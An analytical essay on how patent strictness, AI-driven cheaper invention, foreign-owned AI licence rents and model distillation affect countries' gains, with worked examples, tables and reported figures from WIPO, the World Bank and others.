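Suppose 50 countries of equal size buy the same inventions. There are 1,000 possible inventions, with development costs spread evenly from almost nothing to $500 million. Each invention is worth $20 million to buyers in each country. A firm with a patent in a country collects $10 million there, and buyers keep the other $10 million. Without a patent, the firm earns $1 million from its head start and buyers keep $19 million. A firm develops an invention if its income from all 50 countries covers the development cost.

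| Countries refusing patents | Inventions developed | Buyers' gain in each country that grants them | Buyers' gain in each country that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $10 billion | – |
| 1 | 982 | $9.8 billion | $18.7 billion |
| 25 | 550 | $5.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| All 50 | 100 | – | $1.9 billion |

If one country alone refuses patents, its buyers' gain nearly doubles and the world loses only 18 inventions. Buyers in the other 49 countries bear most of that loss, $8.8 billion between them, which is slightly more than the first country gains. Whatever the others do, each country's buyers are better off if it refuses, because its decision hardly affects how much firms invent. But if all 50 refuse, each country's buyers gain $1.9 billion instead of $10 billion.

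A strict test of obviousness could be more selective, refusing patents only on inventions that firms would develop anyway. In the example, a head start in all 50 countries is worth $50 million, and 100 of the inventions cost less than that to develop, so firms would develop them without patents. If every country refused patents on those 100 and granted the other 900, the world would lose no inventions and each country's buyers would gain $10.9 billion. All countries could therefore adopt such a test together.

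If AI cut every development cost by four-fifths, the most expensive invention would cost $100 million, and half of the inventions would need no patent. Refusing patents on that half would raise each country's gain to $14.5 billion. Even if every country refused all patents, each would gain $9.5 billion, almost as much as if they all granted them. Cheaper invention therefore makes free-riding on other countries' patents much less harmful. This result would not hold for drugs, because of clinical trials, and it would be weaker in any field where AI also shortens the inventor's head start.

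The table leaves out inventors' profits, which a country that imports nearly everything can ignore but a country that wants its own inventors can't. A strict obviousness test at home would hurt that second country's exporters least, since they could still get patents abroad, while firms that sell only at home could not. Suppose an AI-designed treatment for a disease of one country's staple crop would cost $5 million to develop. Its developer would earn $10 million there with a patent, but only $1 million from a head start without one. If the country refuses the patent, nobody will develop the treatment, because there is no foreign market to make up the difference.

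Weak protection, on the other hand, lets local firms copy foreign technology and learn from it. India granted no patents on medicines themselves from 1972 until 2005, and its generic drug makers grew large in those years. This is good evidence that a country can build an industry of skilled imitators without patents, but weaker evidence that it can produce inventors that way. IISD argues more modestly that narrow patents let domestic firms invent around them and build on foreign work. AI strengthens that argument wherever local firms can afford a good model.

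### Who files, and who gets paid

Patent offices do not count AI-assisted inventions, because applicants do not have to report that they used AI. The closest figures cover either all patents or patents on AI technology. Applicants worldwide filed 3.9 million patent applications across all fields in 2025, 6 percent more than the year before, according to *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), a report of WIPO's November figures by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

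| Applicants' country | Applications, 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.9 million | 49% |
| United States | 489,766 | 13% |
| Japan | 466,301 | 12% |
| South Korea | 319,210 | 8% |
| Germany | 132,714 | 3% |

China's lead is larger in generative AI. WIPO counts more than 43,000 patent families from inventors in China across 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the world total. In 2025, American inventors had about 4,380 families, or 12 percent, and Japanese inventors had 3,835, or 10 percent. Most of the Japanese families belong to SoftBank. These figures are based on where the inventors live. If an American company employs an engineer in India, the engineer's patent counts for India, but the profit goes to the American company.

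Few of the Chinese patent families can earn money abroad. In 2025 only 3,297 generative AI families from all countries covered more than one jurisdiction. If the 2024 number was no higher, the two-year total was at most about 6,600. Even if all of those were Chinese, roughly 85 percent of China's families would still cover a single jurisdiction, and anyone outside it could use those inventions without paying.

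Chinese applications still affect patents elsewhere, because prior art counts wherever it was published. An application published in China in 2025 can be used against a later applicant in Europe or the United States, and translation software has made such documents much easier for examiners to find. China's mass filing may therefore make patents harder to get in countries where the Chinese applicants have no rights.

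Counts of applications are also a poor measure of quality. Some applications will never become patents, and an application for a trivial change counts as much as one for a new class of battery. Chinese local governments long paid applicants to file, until the national patent office told them to phase out the subsidies by 2025. Esfandiari (2026), in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, reports on grants, which are a somewhat better measure because an examiner has approved them. But examiners differ in strictness, so even grants are hard to compare between countries. The share of patents that owners pay to keep in force after ten years would be more informative, but nobody will know that share for today's AI patents until the 2030s.

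Countries rank very differently by international payments for the use of intellectual property. According to World Bank figures for 2022, the United States received about $130 billion from abroad and paid about $50 billion. China, which had by far the most patent applications, received about $13 billion and paid about $44 billion. *The Global North Lives Off Intellectual Rents* (2025), from the left-wing research institute Tricontinental, argues that rich countries' patents lock poorer ones into paying indefinitely.

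But these payments are a poor measure of patent income, because they also cover trademarks, franchises and copyright, and because they reflect tax planning. Ireland paid well over $100 billion in 2022, more than any other country, because multinational companies route so much of their income through it. The official figures could also miss much of what countries pay for AI. If a laboratory in Brazil subscribes to an American AI model, statisticians normally record the fee as a computer service, not as a payment for intellectual property.

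### What the governments want

Advocates of strong patents in the United States argue that they keep the country ahead in technology. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, urged the government to treat intellectual property policy as a national security priority. But the United States grants about half of its patents to foreign applicants, so stronger American patents reward Samsung and Huawei on the same terms as Google. Strong patents in other countries would add more to American national income, because American companies collect the profit there and foreign buyers pay the higher prices.

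This helps explain why the United States resists a greater focus on development at WIPO. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, the US delegation objected at a 2026 meeting that "development is not WIPO's core focus or mandate". Developing countries defended their freedom to set their own policies.

China combines mass filing of patents at home with free release of AI models. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes that a US government commission saw these releases as a deliberate attempt to undercut American companies that charge for access. One venture-capital investor estimated that about four in five start-ups using open-weight models build on a Chinese one. Filing patents and giving models away fit together. If good models are free, more of the profit from invention goes to the owners of factories and other complementary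 assets, and China has many factories. Chinese companies can patent the products at home while competition drives down the price of their American rivals' models. This may not be a single plan, since different companies file the patents and release the models, each for its own reasons.

Developing countries have mostly argued for the freedom to set strict patent standards. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation that represents them, has taken this position on medicines for years. Its *Interpretation of TRIPS Flexibilities* (2021) supports "rigorous standards of patentability" to keep out patents that distort competition without making a real technical contribution. Its *Intellectual property and the green technology divide* (2026) recommends stricter standards for climate technology too, along with compulsory licences, by which a government lets others use a patented invention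 without the owner's consent. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the South Centre told WIPO's patent committee in November 2026 to preserve countries' freedom to set their own standards instead of harmonising them.

The demands about AI itself are less specific. In July 2025 Third World Network urged governments to settle whether AI-generated inventions count as inventions under existing law before discussing patents on them. A presentation to WIPO's patent committee that November, which cited Nigerian and Ghanaian law, described a problem with the obviousness test. According to its slides, "nearly all AI inventions look inventive" when judged against human ability, but perhaps none do when judged against AI's ability. A standard between these two is possible, because a skilled person with an ordinary AI tool is more capable than an unaided human and less capable than the best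 AI.

The South Centre's case is convincing for inventions that are cheap to develop, since refusing patents on them does the world little harm. Its weak point is enforcement, because a strict standard needs examiners who know which AI tools are ordinary in each field, and many small patent offices have few examiners. South Africa's office checks only the paperwork, so a stricter standard there would change nothing until somebody challenged a patent in court. Small countries could share the work by pooling examiners or jointly publishing a list of ordinary tools, without adopting the same standard.

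### An economy whose AI profits go abroad

Profit from AI can also leave a country through licence fees, not just through patents. Wossnig simulates an economy of 2,000 households, modelled on Britain, that uses AI owned by a foreign company. Half of the workers do routine work alongside robots and half do cognitive work alongside AI. The foreign company charges a licence fee on top of what the AI costs to run, equal to a quarter of everything the cognitive half of the economy produces. As automation advances, this fee settles at about 13 percent of national output. It goes abroad as a deductible business expense, so the country collects no corporation tax on it.

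In the basic version, the foreign company can spend its income only on assets in the host country. It therefore buys up local businesses, and in the end owns 69 percent of the country's capital. Wossnig compares several ways of taxing it:

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
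| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax does little because competition has already driven down the profit on robots. Booking the AI company's income in another country reduces the revenue from the levy, but moving its servers abroad does not, because the levy falls on what customers in the country buy. In a version where the owner can easily shift its income this way, a package of taxes raises 5.3 percent of output instead of 7.6 percent, and the foreign share of capital rises from 34 to 48 percent.

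The 69 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the company must reinvest locally. If it instead takes all its income home as goods, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but output is about a quarter to a third lower because there is less investment. If the company responds to taxes by supplying less AI, output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level. The model also largely leaves out customers' gains from cheaper goods, which accounted for most of the value of past innovations.

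Wossnig warns that the rent is "calibrated, not estimated". The markup comes from studies of other industries, and the leading AI developers were losing money. On a rough comparison, the assumption is far from present conditions. Thirteen percent of Britain's output would be about $500 billion a year, while Anthropic's worldwide revenue of about $68 billion a year is less than 0.07 percent of world output. The simulation is useful for comparing taxes on a large foreign-held rent if one appears, but it is not evidence that one will.

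More competition would reduce this fee, but a stricter obviousness test would not, because the company charges for the use of its model and not for a patented invention. In the simulation, when competition from open-weight models removes the markup, foreign ownership falls towards zero, but the government has no rent left to tax. Competition also avoids the political difficulty of a levy. Wossnig notes that Canada and India have both dropped taxes on digital companies under American pressure. If the AI company is based at home, the profit stays in the country, but it goes to people who already own capital, which makes wealth more unequal.

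A government could also get a share of the rent by investing. Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, where the state collects investment returns on public assets as well as taxes. A country that imports AI could hold shares in the foreign developers through a public fund. If the developers became very profitable, the country would get back some of what its citizens pay them. It would lose money if they did not, and a poor country may have nothing to invest.

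### Copying a model by asking it questions

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This can be far cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch.

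Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily determine how much it contributed, because the companies do not publish all their training data.

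Patents give the American developers little help. A patent on a training method would require them to publish the method, and an American patent generally does not cover training done in a Chinese data centre. A Chinese patent might, but the owner would have to prove what a rival had done on the rival's own computers. WIPO sees OpenAI's small number of patents as a sign that the company relies on trade secrets and speed. Trade secret law protects a model's parameters, but distillation doesn't use them. It uses the model's answers, and it is much less clear that the law protects answers the developer sells to any subscriber.

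That leaves OpenAI's contracts, which ban customers from building competing models, and Anthropic's, which contain a similar restriction. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a company that gets the model's answers through a reseller or a false account is hard to pursue. If it then releases its own model with open weights, people who download that model have no agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers can limit how many questions a customer asks, check who their customers are and hide the model's reasoning, but each measure also makes the product less useful to honest customers.

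In the short run, distillation mostly benefits countries that own no leading AI developer. In the earlier pricing example, a better free alternative cuts the most that the owner of the best model can charge from $80 million to $20 million, and laboratories in importing countries would keep the difference. This gain may not last if developers can no longer recover the cost of training. Developers could also stop selling access to their best models and use them in-house to make inventions for sale. They would then need patents in the countries where they sell those inventions, so each country's test of obviousness would affect how much its buyers pay for AI.
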